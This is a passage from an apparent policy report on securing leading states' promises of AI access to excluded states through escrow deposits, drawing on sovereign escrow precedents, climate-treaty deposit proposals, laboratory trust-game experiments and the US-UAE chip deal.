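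Excluded states might also want the power to forgive a charge, just as the head of a US agency can reduce or waive liquidated damages. They should use it jointly, because otherwise a leading state could offer each of them a small favor in return for a waiver, and the poorest would find it hardest to refuse.

Even an honest safety delay should suspend the penalty only for a limited time. Otherwise, a leading state that kept finding new dangers would never owe anything, and the excluded states would go on observing limits in return for access that may never come. Under the World Bank template, the parties seek a solution after 60 days of continuous disruption, or 120 days in total, and either may end the contract if they find none. An AI agreement would need a longer limit, perhaps two quarters in any five years. After that, the leading state should pay the $1.5 billion a quarter that its delay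 costs the others, however good its reasons, but not the extra amount meant to deter bad faith.

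## Choosing who holds the money: sovereign escrow accounts

A $6 billion deposit deters delay only if the leading state cannot get it back while delivery is late. So someone else has to hold the money, under rules that the leading state cannot change alone. The AI proposals discussed so far contain no such rules, but governments have put billions of dollars into similar accounts for other reasons. The terms suggested below for AI are inferences from four of those accounts.

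### The account that secured claims against Iran

In January 1981 Iran held 52 Americans, and the United States held billions of dollars of Iran's money. Algeria arranged a settlement, the Algiers Accords, which used two escrows. The Dutch government printed their text with a related agreement in *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (Tractatenblad, 1981).

The first escrow account was used to exchange the money for the prisoners. When the parties signed on January 19, the United States moved about $8 billion of Iranian assets into escrow. Iran would get the money once Algeria certified that the 52 Americans had safely left. If either side called off the deal and the Americans stayed in Iran, the money would go back to the United States. Algeria only had to confirm their departure, which was easy to observe, and they left the next day.

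The second escrow, the Security Account, had to last much longer. Many Americans had claims against Iran for unpaid debts and seized property, and the accords moved these claims from US courts to a new tribunal in The Hague. To guarantee payment, Iran left $1 billion of its recovered money in the account. A subsidiary managed by the Dutch central bank held the money in the name of Algeria's central bank, which acted as escrow agent. The Netherlands and the United States agreed that no creditor could seize the money in either country, and the bank could not invest it in the United States or Iran.

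The account paid the tribunal's awards. Whenever payments took the balance below $500 million, Iran had to top it up promptly, and it did so for many years. On November 5, 1992, several large awards reduced the balance to about $254 million, and Iran stopped replenishing it. The United States brought Case A28 in September 1993. Iran replied that the account already held more than enough, because only two private claims remained, worth at most $62 million before interest.

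The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal rejected this argument in *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000). The accords required a balance of $500 million in the account until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award, and the parties could have written a guarantee that shrank over time. The tribunal did not order Iran to pay, but said it expected Iran to comply. It also refused to let the United States restore the balance by paying its own debts to Iran into the account.

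Iran still paid nothing. In 2004 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, in *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT*, "requested" that Iran comply, its usual wording for an order. The Tribunal acknowledged that it could not enforce its decisions, and held that it had no power to suspend Iran's own claims against the United States until Iran complied.

The account still mostly served its purpose, since Iran told the tribunal that private American claimants had received everything they had won. Claimants could rely on the money Iran had already deposited, but not on its promise to deposit more. A leading state's promise to refill a deposit would have the same weakness.

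### Libya and the Lockerbie families

The closest precedent for an AI access deposit is Libya's settlement over the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 above Lockerbie, Scotland. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 victims. Libya put up the money, but the payments depended on whether other states, chiefly the United States, lifted restrictions on the country. The families' lawyers had expected to hold the money at either the Bank of England or the Bank for International Settlements, a bank in Basel owned by central banks, according to OODA Loop (2003). Fox News' *Libya, Families of Victims of Pan Am 103 Bombing Agree* reported that they chose the Bank for International Settlements.

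The first $4 million for each victim was due when the UN lifted its sanctions, according to Dawn's *Libya begins transferring Lockerbie compensation money*. France threatened to veto the lifting of sanctions unless Libya paid more to the relatives of 170 people killed on a French airliner. The vote was delayed by more than three weeks, until those relatives had their own framework agreement, Dawn reported. France was not a party to the escrow, but it gained bargaining power because the payment depended on a vote it could veto.

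The second $4 million depended on the United States lifting its own sanctions. President Bush removed most of the remaining trade sanctions on September 20, 2004, according to MEED's *US lifts trade sanctions*. The last $2 million depended on the United States removing Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Libya was still on the list when the deadline passed, and it took back about half a billion dollars. The central bank official who announced the withdrawal gave no reason, according to Fox News' *Libya Withdraws Lockerbie Victims' Money*.

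Much like an excluded state, Libya had made concessions and was waiting for access to trade and finance. The escrow protected it well because the money depended only on whether Libya was still on the list, so nobody had to prove that the United States had acted in bad faith.

But the $540 million at stake belonged to the victims' families, and the US government, which controlled the list, lost nothing by missing the deadline. In an AI agreement, the government that controls access should therefore make the deposit. We can learn little from this case about how strongly money can influence such a decision, because Washington also had security reasons for what it did. MEED linked an earlier easing of sanctions to Libya giving up its weapons of mass destruction program.

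The families had to wait for another agreement, in August 2008, when Libya promised a lump sum of $1.5 billion for American claims over several attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Claims against Libya*. JURIST's *Libya makes final payment to terrorism compensation fund* (2008) reported that after Libya had paid, President Bush restored its immunity in US courts and the pending cases there ended. Libya therefore received a further concession for money that included compensation for Lockerbie.

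### The oil account whose rules Chad rewrote

In 2000 the World Bank agreed to support a $3.7 billion pipeline that would carry Chad's oil through Cameroon to the coast. In return, Chad's direct oil revenue had to go into an escrow account at Citibank in London, with an independent body to monitor it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chad's Oil Troubles*. A Chadian law reserved 10 percent of royalties and dividends for future generations and most of the rest for reducing poverty, according to the World Bank's *Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development and Pipeline Project*.

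On December 29, 2005, Chad's parliament changed that law. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006), the amendments raised the general budget's share from 15 to 30 percent, added security to the list of priorities and released more than $36 million from the fund for future generations. The World Bank suspended its loans to Chad, which automatically froze the London account under Chad's agreement with the Bank. Chad's finance minister called the freeze "totally unjustified", according to Down To Earth's *Frozen account* (2006).

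The freeze got Chad to negotiate, but it did not restore the original rules. The World Bank resumed lending for the project in April 2006. In July it accepted Chad's promise to spend 70 percent of its revenue on programs to reduce poverty, but campaigners objected that this did not repair the damage, according to GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters*. The Bank later pulled out altogether and blamed Chad for breaking the agreement, according to fDi Intelligence's *World Bank pulls out of Chad oil plan*.

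The Bank's influence had probably been shrinking for some time. Its lending program for the pipeline was worth $300 million, while fDi Intelligence put the income from Chad's oil at $1.4 billion a year. Chad had also kept control of the spending rules, because they were part of its own law. A leading state's legislature would have the same control over a deposit governed by national law. The deposit's terms should therefore be in the contract with the holder, and the leading state should need the excluded states' consent to change them.

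### Iranian money in Qatar

In 2023 Iran and the United States agreed to move $6 billion of Iranian money to banks in Qatar, where Iran could spend it only on humanitarian goods. Later that year, the United States and Qatar stopped Iran from using it.

The $6 billion was still in Qatar in the summer of 2026. On June 17 the presidents of the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war between their countries. It called for the release of restricted Iranian funds, and The Jerusalem Post's *US, Qatar work to release billions to Iran for humanitarian goods* described a plan to start with the $6 billion. Iran's president announced on June 29 that Qatar would release it, but US officials said no money had moved, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran's president says USD 6 billion in frozen assets in Qatar* (2026).

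A day later, Qatar's foreign ministry spokesman said that any transfer depended on the parties' consent and the progress of the talks, according to the Azerbaijani news site Зеркало.az's *Катар заявил об отсутствии прогресса по разморозке $6 млрд иранских активов* (2026). Dunya News' *Qatar denies transfer of Iran's $6 billion funds to Tehran* (2026) reported in July that the money remained in Qatari banks under US restrictions.

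An account that pays out only when both sides consent is useless as security against either, because a party that has broken its promise can refuse to consent. A deposit securing promised access to AI therefore needs a payment order that does not require the leading state's signature when payment is due.

### Where to keep the money and who can seize it

The holder of the deposit should be outside both the leading state and the excluded states, since an excluded state that held it might be tempted to contrive a breach. Citibank's London branch would have been a poor choice for securing an American promise, because its parent company answers to US regulators. The 1981 arrangement was better because one country's central bank supervised the account and another's gave the instructions, so neither could pay out alone.

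Outsiders can also try to claim the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Justice for United States Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Act* (2025) notes that US courts have awarded victims of terrorism billions of dollars against countries such as Iran and Cuba. Some victims have collected from those countries' assets. In one case, the US Supreme Court upheld a law that gave creditors about $1.75 billion belonging to Iran's central bank, according to Gibson Dunn's *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026).

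If an excluded state faced similar judgments, creditors could seize its compensation as it passed through an American bank. Every country that holds the money or that it passes through should agree to protect it from outside creditors. The 1981 agreement gave this protection only in the Netherlands and the United States. The parties themselves, however, have to give up their immunity in lawsuits to enforce the deposit's terms, as the banks that ran the Security Account did.

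A deposit securing an American promise should not be in dollars, because most dollar payments pass through banks that the United States controls. It could be in euros, Swiss francs or gold, but these can lose value against the dollar. If the account held $6 billion worth of euros and the euro fell 20 percent against the dollar, the deposit would be worth $4.8 billion. The leading state should have to make up such losses.

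### Certificates, judgments and deadlock

Case A28 took more than seven years from claim to decision. At that speed, a model promised for 2030 would be out of date before anyone ruled that it was late. A certificate is much faster. In the earlier draft clause, the registrar publishes the number of days of delay each month. The holder could pay based on that number, with a short period for correcting errors and no power to reopen the question.

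The certificate has to depend on events that no other government can block. If release required a UN vote, for example, any state with a veto could ask for a favor first, as France did in 2003.

The parties also need a rule for what happens to the money if no certificate arrives, perhaps because one side has refused to appoint its members of the registrar's board. Suppose $2.4 billion is at stake for the quarter. If the money goes back to the leading state, that state can deliver late and still keep it by blocking the registrar. If it goes to the excluded states, they can collect it by doing the same, even when delivery is on time. If it stays where it is, as in Qatar, the side that minds waiting less has the advantage.

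Sending the money to a fund that neither side controls would be safer. A leading state that delivered on time would then need the certificate to recover its money, and the excluded states would need it to get compensation. A leading state that delivered late would lose the money either way, so it would gain nothing by obstructing. Excluded states could still obstruct out of spite, so the agreement should also name a deputy registrar.

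### Top-ups, interest and forfeited money

Interest would do little to refill the account. At 4 percent, $6 billion earns $240 million a year, which would cover about nine days of delay at the rate in the last section. Case A28 suggests another method. The tribunal would not let the United States pay its debts to Iran into the Security Account, partly because it was unwilling to assume that Iran would stay in default. The parties to an AI agreement could agree in advance that if the leading state failed to top up the deposit, excluded states that owed it money could make their repayments into the account.

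The Algiers Accords did not say what should happen to the interest on the Security Account. The United States wanted it added to the account and Iran wanted it back. The tribunal kept the interest in a separate account that Iran could draw on to top up the Security Account. In another dispute, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986) considered about $399 million, including interest, left in a New York account after the United States had used the account to repay Iran's bank loans. A final order to return most of the money came only in 1987, six years after the accords.

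The agreement should also set a closing date for the escrow account. The Security Account was to stay open until Iran had paid every award, and the tribunal still had cases pending in 2026, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34*.

Of the $2.4 billion forfeited for a late quarter, $1.5 billion would go to the excluded states, equal to their loss in the earlier calculation, and the other $0.9 billion would go to the neutral fund. The fund must not spend that money in the leading state. If it paid for safety research at the leading state's own companies, the state's net loss would be only $1.5 billion, which was too little to deter delay in the last section's example.

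If the agreement does not firmly fix where the money will go, whoever controls it may use it for something else. In 2026 a source told CBS News that the US Treasury would use Iranian assets to help American allies in the Gulf recover from Iranian attacks (*Treasury Department plans to use Iranian assets to help U.S. Gulf allies*).

### A specimen term sheet

The terms below would secure the access that State A owes from January 1, 2030 to December 31, 2034. The amounts are part of the same invented example.

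| Term | Provision |
|---|---|
| Deposit | State A's treasury pays in the equivalent of $6 billion before the excluded states' limits take effect. |
| Holders | Three central banks outside State A and the excluded states hold a third each. The central bank of a fourth country acts as escrow agent. |
| Assets | Euros, Swiss francs and gold. The holders buy nothing issued in State A or in its currency. |
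| Immunity | The holders' countries, and any others through which payments pass, bar seizure by outside creditors. The parties waive their own immunity in lawsuits to enforce these terms. |
| Charge | $26 million for each day of delay, and part of that for a day of poor service, according to the registrar's score. Excused safety delays are free up to the agreed limit. |
| Payment order | The registrar's monthly certificate. The holders pay 30 days later, unless an arbitrator has found an error in the test records. |
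| Deadlock | If the registrar issues no certificates for a quarter, the deputy has 60 days to do so. After that, $2.4 billion goes to the neutral fund. |
| Minimum balance | $4.8 billion until September 30, 2034, then $2.4 billion. State A makes up any shortfall within 30 days of notice. |
| Failure to top up | Excluded states pay what they owe State A's government into the account until it reaches the minimum. These payments cancel their debts. |
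| Forfeited money | For each full day's charge, $16 million goes to the excluded states in proportion to their promised access, and $10 million to the neutral fund. |
| Interest and closure | Interest stays in the account. State A receives whatever remains after the last certificate. |
| Amendment | State A and two-thirds of the excluded states must agree. A change in national law does not alter the terms. |

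The minimum falls for the last quarter because State A can then lose at most about $2.4 billion. Iran wanted a guarantee that shrank like this but had not negotiated one.

If State A began service on March 1, 2030, 59 days late, it would forfeit about $1.53 billion, of which $944 million would go to the excluded states and $590 million to the neutral fund. The account's balance would fall to about $4.47 billion, so State A would owe a top-up of $334 million. If it refused and the excluded states owed it only $100 million a year, their repayments would take more than three years to fill the gap. But the account would still hold enough to cover another 171 days of delay. As with the Security Account, most of the protection comes from the money paid in at the start.

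Leading states would probably object most to the payment order, because it lets a technical body move billions of dollars without a hearing. They could ask for more time to challenge the certificate. This would do the excluded states little harm as long as the money stayed out of the leading state's reach in the meantime.

### Whether any account can bind the United States

Gibson Dunn puts Iran's reserves at roughly $100 billion, most of them in accounts outside the United States. Washington has no legal control over those accounts, but the banks that hold the money generally won't send it to Iran because they fear losing access to the US financial system. The United States could make the same threat to a bank in Basel or Amsterdam that was about to pay out an American deposit.

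This system can obstruct even an American government that wants to pay. In 2016 the United States paid Iran $400 million to settle part of a claim and delivered the money in cash because of its own sanctions, according to Mondaq. A president acting alone also cannot remove sanctions written into law, so a president's promise to let the holders pay might not be enough.

But it is easier to stop a payment than to get the money back. If the United States frightened the holders into doing nothing, the excluded states would get no compensation, but the United States still wouldn't have its $6 billion. The deposit would therefore keep much of its deterrent effect, as long as the United States did not expect to recover the money later. If it saw a 40 percent chance of recovering whatever it forfeited, a $2.4 billion charge would be an expected loss of only $1.44 billion, and the quarterly charge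 needed to deter delay would rise from $2 billion to about $3.3 billion.

The choice of holder can reduce that chance. A commercial bank can lose its business if it loses access to dollars, but punishing the central banks of three friendly countries would disrupt America's own banks and alliances, so a threat to do so is less credible. Gold also helps, because a central bank can transfer ownership of bars in its vault without sending a payment through New York. The United States has never made a determined attempt to defeat any of these precautions.

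China has much less power over world payments than the United States, so the same account would constrain it more. If both countries posted $6 billion, the excluded states would have better security from China than from the United States. A larger US deposit would only partly correct this. The account can constrain the United States only while coercing the holders would hurt it more than losing the deposit, and a larger deposit gives it more reason to coerce them.

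## Getting states to pay deposits in advance: proposals and laboratory tests

An escrow account gives no security until a leading state pays into it. For almost two decades, researchers on climate treaties have worked on how to get states to pay deposits in advance. No climate treaty has adopted their schemes, so the evidence comes from economic models and laboratory games played for small sums. The conclusions for AI are inferences from these models and games.

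### Why Kyoto's penalties did not bind

The Kyoto Protocol's Enforcement Branch could penalize countries that missed their emissions targets, according to *Enforcing the Kyoto Protocol* (2007). The main penalty was that for every ton a country emitted above its limit in 2008–2012, it would lose 1.3 tons from its allowance for the next period. But the country had not yet accepted a limit for that period, so it could hold out for a generous one or decline to take part.

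Hovi, Greaker and colleagues (2012) point out in *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* that the penalties were not legally binding either, and that nothing would happen to a country that ignored them. According to Amundsen, Lie and colleagues (2014) in *Effective climate agreement not likely*, Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, a year before the first period ended and before it faced any penalty, and left without repercussions.

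Canada, the United States and the European Union had all favored enforcement during the negotiations. An account quoted in *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* suggests that these governments expected the Enforcement Branch to act against other countries. A leading state in AI could not expect that, because only leading states would have money on deposit.

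### Paying before the promise falls due

Hovi and colleagues propose that each country deposit a significant sum when it ratifies a climate treaty and more every year until the commitment period begins. An international secretariat would hold the money. At the end of the period, countries that had met their targets would get everything back with interest, and the others would lose some or all of their deposits.

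They recommend a deposit at least as large as the cost of the promised cuts. If those cuts cost $10 billion and the country has deposited $10 billion, it saves nothing by breaking its promise, and it loses whatever benefit its own cuts would have brought it. The country should also forfeit the money if it withdraws. Otherwise, a state in Canada's position could withdraw and reclaim its deposit.

McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, says that enforcement requires a penalty large enough to deter a breach and someone who will actually impose it. A deposit makes the penalty easier to impose because the holder only has to keep money it already has. McEvoy also considers imperfect monitoring, which affects how large the penalty must be. By the formula used earlier for late access, a $10 billion deposit would have to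 rise to $20 billion if inspectors caught only half of all breaches.

### A deposit that counts only if everyone pays

A country can still refuse to pay while benefiting from other countries' cuts. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, deal with this in two stages. First, every country decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If any country refuses, the institution refunds the others and nobody is bound. If all pay, each gets its deposit back only if it then makes its agreed contribution.

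Take five countries that each promise 10 units of cuts. Each unit costs the country that makes it 1 and brings every country a benefit of 0.4. If all five keep their word, each spends 10 and receives 20. A country that cheats alone saves 10 but loses 4 in benefits from its own cuts, so it gains 6. In general, the deposit has to exceed

(a − b)c,

where a is the cost of a unit, b is the country's own benefit from that unit, and c is the number of units it promised. Here the deposit has to exceed 6, while the rule of Hovi and colleagues would require 10. For access to AI the two rules come close together, because a leading state gets little direct benefit from the access it gives to others.

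A country cannot lose by paying in this scheme. It gets its deposit back if another country refuses, and its payment secures a bargain worth 10 if all the others pay. But if the institution keeps even a small fee from every deposit, a country that pays while another refuses loses the fee, so each will pay only if it expects the rest to do so. Gerber and Wichardt show that there are then two stable outcomes, one where everyone pays and one where nobody does. An AI agreement should therefore refund deposits in full if it fails to start, and cover its set-up costs from another source.

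### Experiments with groups

Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested a similar scheme in the laboratory. Players decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before they chose how much to contribute to a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Groups achieved nearly all of the possible gains when the agreement required everyone to join. Deposits worked much less well, and sometimes made matters worse, when only some players had to join.

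Other experiments had similar results. McEvoy (2008) found that groups provided much more of a public good when everyone had to join before an agreement could form. In *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, players could stay out of an agreement, or join and then break their promise. Penalties for breaking a promise improved compliance only when there were also penalties for staying out.

These results matter most when there is more than one leading state. Suppose two leading states each value the excluded states' restraint at 100 and expect to lose 30 by delivering their share of access. If the limits take effect as soon as one has posted a deposit, the other can stay out and keep 100 instead of 70. If the limits take effect only once both have posted deposits, staying out leaves it with 0. But either leading state can then block the agreement. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement*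 recommends the opposite approach for climate treaties, in which willing countries agree on enforcement first and draw in the reluctant ones later.

Limits that tighten in steps could reconcile the two. For example, the excluded states could accept lighter limits, worth 50 to each leading state, once one leading state has posted a deposit, and full limits once both have. The first to post gets 20 after paying for access, which is better than no agreement. The second gets 50 if it stays out and 70 if it joins, so it joins. In this example, any lighter limits worth between 30 and 70 would work.

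There is less reason to require every excluded state to join, because if all 150 had to sign before the deposit took effect, any one of them could demand a favor before signing.

### Deposits too small to deter

A leading state may offer a deposit that is smaller than its gain from delay. Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that such deposits can still help, even when players are unsure how much they will benefit from the public good. They suggest that paying in advance helps players coordinate.

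A more recent experiment is less favorable to small deposits. *The voluntary adoption of biodegradable fishing gear* (Hill, Cherry and colleagues, 2026) compared agreements with no deposit, a partly deterrent deposit and a fully deterrent one, among players of different sizes. Agreements without deposits formed more often, but fewer players adopted the gear. The fully deterrent deposit did best, particularly with large players, who most resemble leading states.

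But in all these games, everyone contributes to a common good and fears that the others will not. The trust game described earlier is closer to the excluded states' position. *Efficiency in the trust game* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2007) added an escrow account to that game.

In their version, an investor has 2 points and can keep or invest them. If invested, they become 8 points and go to an allocator, who either splits them equally or keeps them all. Before the investor decides, the allocator can place points in escrow, which are lost only if the allocator keeps all 8. Keeping all 8 gives the allocator 4 more points than splitting them, so an escrow of 6 should make sharing worthwhile, but an escrow of 3 should not.

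The experiment had 288 participants, mostly undergraduates from University College London and Exeter University. They usually played in sessions of 20 and changed partners each round. After five rounds without escrow, some groups continued without it for ten more rounds, while others could put up to 3 or up to 6 points in escrow. A point was worth £1, but participants were paid for only two randomly chosen rounds and earned about £10 on average. The table shows the last ten rounds, with average earnings calculated from the published counts.

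| Allocator's escrow | Investors who invested | Allocators who then shared | Investor's average earnings | Allocator's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None possible | 40% | 41% | 1.85 | 2.55 |
| 3, the most allowed | 59% | 39% | 1.75 | 2.71 |
| 3, when 6 was allowed | 23% | 38% | 1.89 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 92% | 97% | 3.74 | 3.63 |

The escrow of 6 worked almost as well as theory predicts, and both sides earned more. The escrow of 3 led investors to trust the other side, but when that was the largest escrow allowed, they earned less than the 2 points they could have had by never investing, and sharing fell to zero by the last round. The equivalent in the running AI example would be a penalty of $1.5 billion per quarter, 75% of the $2 billion needed to deter delay.

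Investors were much more suspicious of an escrow of 3 when the allocator could have chosen 6. Their suspicion seems mistaken, since allocators shared about equally often in both cases, though only eight investors took the risk when 6 was available. A rich leading state that offers $4 billion when it could afford $16 billion may face the same suspicion, even if it intends to deliver.

Who chose the escrow made little difference. When a computer imposed an escrow of 6 in other sessions, every investor invested and 95 percent of allocators shared. Excluded states should therefore care more about the size of a deposit than about how willingly the leading state paid it.

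In this experiment, a forfeited escrow went to no one, so investors could rely only on its deterrent effect. Excluded states might trust a leading state more readily if they would also receive some of the forfeited money, given the evidence on compensation that Raub draws from *Hostages as a commitment device* and later experiments.

Penalties can also weaken people's inclination to cooperate, an effect researchers call crowding out. Bracht and Feltovich found only limited signs of it. They also describe an experiment by Houser and colleagues in which investors got the return they had asked for when the threatened sanctions were strong, but often got nothing when they were weak. Together with the escrow results, this suggests that a token deposit is a poor substitute for a sufficient one.

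### From students to governments

The small stakes are probably not the main weakness of this evidence. Bracht and Feltovich report that trust games without escrow have given broadly similar results in rich and poor countries, including in one study where the stake was two weeks' income.

A bigger difference is that the students decided for themselves and with their own money. A government deposits taxpayers' money, while its companies and security services may get most of the gain from delay. The government may also have left office by the time access is due, and its successor may value the refund and the lead in AI differently.

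The laboratory setup also removed most of the reasons to refuse a deposit. A computer held the points and always judged correctly whether an allocator had shared. The escrow cost nothing, and no player could threaten the holder. Even so, allocators who could post a deposit of 6 points did so only 76 percent of the time. Governments would probably hesitate more, because they would face real costs and a judge who could make mistakes.

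None of the experiments combined one or two powerful debtors with a large group of creditors. They support the idea that a large enough deposit makes a promise believable, but provide little evidence about whether the United States or China would pay one. Amundsen and colleagues report that Hovi doubts strong enforcement is politically feasible for climate treaties. The United States has supported strong enforcement in some negotiations, but China objects on principle to international intervention in its domestic affairs, and any country can block a decision that requires consensus.

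Leading states nevertheless have a reason to pay the deposit, because excluded states can refuse to show restraint until they receive it. Countries negotiating over the climate often lack this reason, since a country that rejects a climate treaty still benefits from everyone else's cuts.

### What it costs to lock up the money

For a leading state that delivers on time, the main cost of a deposit is the difference between what it pays to borrow the money and what the account earns. In the earlier example, a deposit of $16 billion was needed to deter delays of up to eight quarters. If the state borrows at 4 percent and the account earns 2 percent, the deposit costs it $0.32 billion a year, or $1.6 billion over five years of promised access. If a third of the deposit were in gold, which pays no interest, the annual cost would be about $0.43 billion, leaving aside changes in the gold price.

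Better monitoring lowers this cost. If judges catch 90 percent of delays, $8.9 billion in deposits is enough, and locking it up would cost $0.18 billion a year. The parties could spend up to $0.14 billion a year on better monitoring without losing money overall.

Raub lists other drawbacks of posting a hostage, such as legal fees, lost flexibility and the risk that the holder will not return it. For a leading state, mistaken penalties could easily cost more than interest. With a penalty of $2.4 billion a quarter, a 2 percent chance of a false finding each quarter costs a punctual state about $0.19 billion a year on average. A 10 percent chance costs $0.96 billion, three times the interest on the $16 billion deposit, so a leading state has good reason to want an accurate registrar.

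### Paying by installments

A legislature may be reluctant to approve $16 billion in one vote. The yearly payments in the climate proposal spread out the cost. They also suit the excluded states, which have little to lose when the limits begin and more to lose with each year of restraint.

If the limits start three years before access is due, the leading state could pay $4 billion at the start and another $4 billion at the end of each year, bringing the account to $16 billion on the due date. Locking up the money during those three years would cost $0.48 billion, half of what it would cost to lock up the full $16 billion from the start.

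The leading state might stop paying, as Iran did when it had to refill the Security Account. A missed installment should therefore count as a breach. The leading state would forfeit what it had already paid, and the excluded states could drop their limits. Those states would still have lost the years they spent observing the limits, so the early installments should not be too small.

A deposit can also be reused. Gerber and Wichardt note that a country has to afford both its deposit and its contribution, which can put an ambitious target out of reach. They suggest dividing the target into steps and refunding the deposit after each step so that it can secure the next. For AI, a leading state might deposit enough for one year's access, recover the money at the end of the year and deposit it again. This ties up less money, but the leading state could stop at each renewal. Reusing deposits therefore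 works better when excluded states can quickly end the limits than when the limits have already left them far behind.

### What excluded states could offer in return

Excluded states could pay the cost of locking up the deposit. If 100 of them split the annual cost of $0.32 billion equally, each would pay $3.2 million a year, though in practice richer states would pay more. A late quarter costs them $1.5 billion in total, so the deposit is worth paying for if it prevents slightly more than one late quarter every five years. But they should keep these charges low, because McEvoy found that groups provided less of a public good when members had to finance enforcement themselves.

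They could also offer stricter limits in return for a larger deposit, much as Williamson's manufacturer charged a lower price to a customer who posted a pledge. For example, an $8 billion deposit might secure a cap on the largest training runs, and a $16 billion deposit might add inspections of data centers. The leading state could then compare each increase in the deposit with what it would get in return.

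Finally, excluded states could post deposits of their own, which they would lose if they broke the limits. The amounts would have to reflect what each state could afford, and the poorest might need a donor to pay for them. Leading states could then tell their legislatures that the penalties applied to everyone. They might also support enforcement, as Canada once did, because they expected other countries to pay the penalties.

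## Using data centers and supplies abroad as security

Leading states may hesitate to deposit cash, but their companies already put expensive equipment abroad for commercial reasons. An excluded state could tax or seize an American company's data center on its territory if promised access came late. States that sell materials or machines to AI companies could also stop selling. The benefit-sharing proposals discussed earlier use neither data centers nor supplies as security. The evidence comes from older investment disputes and one large chip deal, and applying it to promised access is an inference.

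### How a foreign investment becomes a hostage

A mining company that has not yet invested can choose among several countries, so a government has to offer it good terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move the mine elsewhere, and the government can raise taxes or seize the property. Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe the company's assets as "transformed into hostages".

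Chile nationalized the copper mines of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and got nothing. Eden and colleagues take both cases from a study by Theodore Moran, who concluded that companies could protect themselves by making seizure more damaging for the host country.

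Vernon's companies gave hostages without meaning to, but in a 1986 article on trade agreements, Beth and Robert Yarbrough considered governments that do so deliberately. Each government puts at risk something that loses value if the bargain fails, as Williamson's two oil companies did. Morrison (1994), in *Efficient Breach of International Agreements*, builds on the Yarbroughs' work and calls the temptation to break a promise once its benefits have arrived "temporal opportunism". In his example, one country invests in another's copper mine, and the host must then resist taking it.

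An AI agreement could require the leading state's companies to invest on the excluded states' territory before the access falls due.

A data center gives its host country less power over the foreign company than a mine does. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries and found that where technology kept changing, power shifted to the host very slowly, and the company's power might even grow. Eden and colleagues describe the same pattern in Mexico, where the government's bargaining power over foreign car makers was greatest before they entered. Once they had entered, local firms came to depend on them, and the government still wanted their next technology. AI changes much faster than car making did, so a host that seized this year's chips would probably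 lose its chance of getting next year's.

### The chip deal between the United States and the UAE

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) pledged investment in exchange for AI chips and then waited for access to them, though it did not agree to limit its own AI. It agreed on a framework with the United States in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf. The preliminary terms allowed the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030, according to TechInformed. In return, the UAE would invest a matching amount in the United States. Its total pledge was about $1.4 trillion over ten years, The Decoder's *USA approves billion-dollar Nvidia AI chip exports* reported. That is more than two and a half times the country's annual GDP, which Fortune (2025) put at roughly $540 billion.

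Many of the chips were for a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, expects it to be the largest such facility outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 is developing the campus's main computing cluster with American partners, including Nvidia.

Nearly five months later, the deal had stalled. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had to approve the exports, insisted that the Emiratis finalize their American investments first, according to investingLive (2025), which summarized a Wall Street Journal report. Concerns about China also held up the deal. The delay frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and several Trump administration officials, Tom's Hardware reported.

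In October, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported the first licenses under the deal. They covered several billion dollars' worth of chips for American customers such as Oracle to use in the UAE, but none for G42. The approval came after the UAE made concrete plans for a matching investment, according to Arabian Business. In November, Microsoft announced that it had also received licenses in September, under safeguards it called "stringent", according to Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). Microsoft already had more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the country under licenses from the Biden administration.

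G42 got its own approval on November 19, 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed it to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. That limit was 7 percent of the yearly total in the preliminary terms, although that total also covered American companies' data centers in the UAE.

The largest change came on July 10, 2026, when the United States stopped requiring licenses for chips going to approved recipients in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the UAE's government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Every end user of a shipment has to be on the list. The two Emirati companies will come off it on April 6, 2027, unless they become US companies or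 obtain a new approval first.

The stated reasons for the rule include the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE's new status also makes it easier for the country to import military equipment and satellites. Israel and Saudi Arabia do not have this status. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of a Trump cryptocurrency company, and that sensitive technology might reach China.

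### Who held whose hostage

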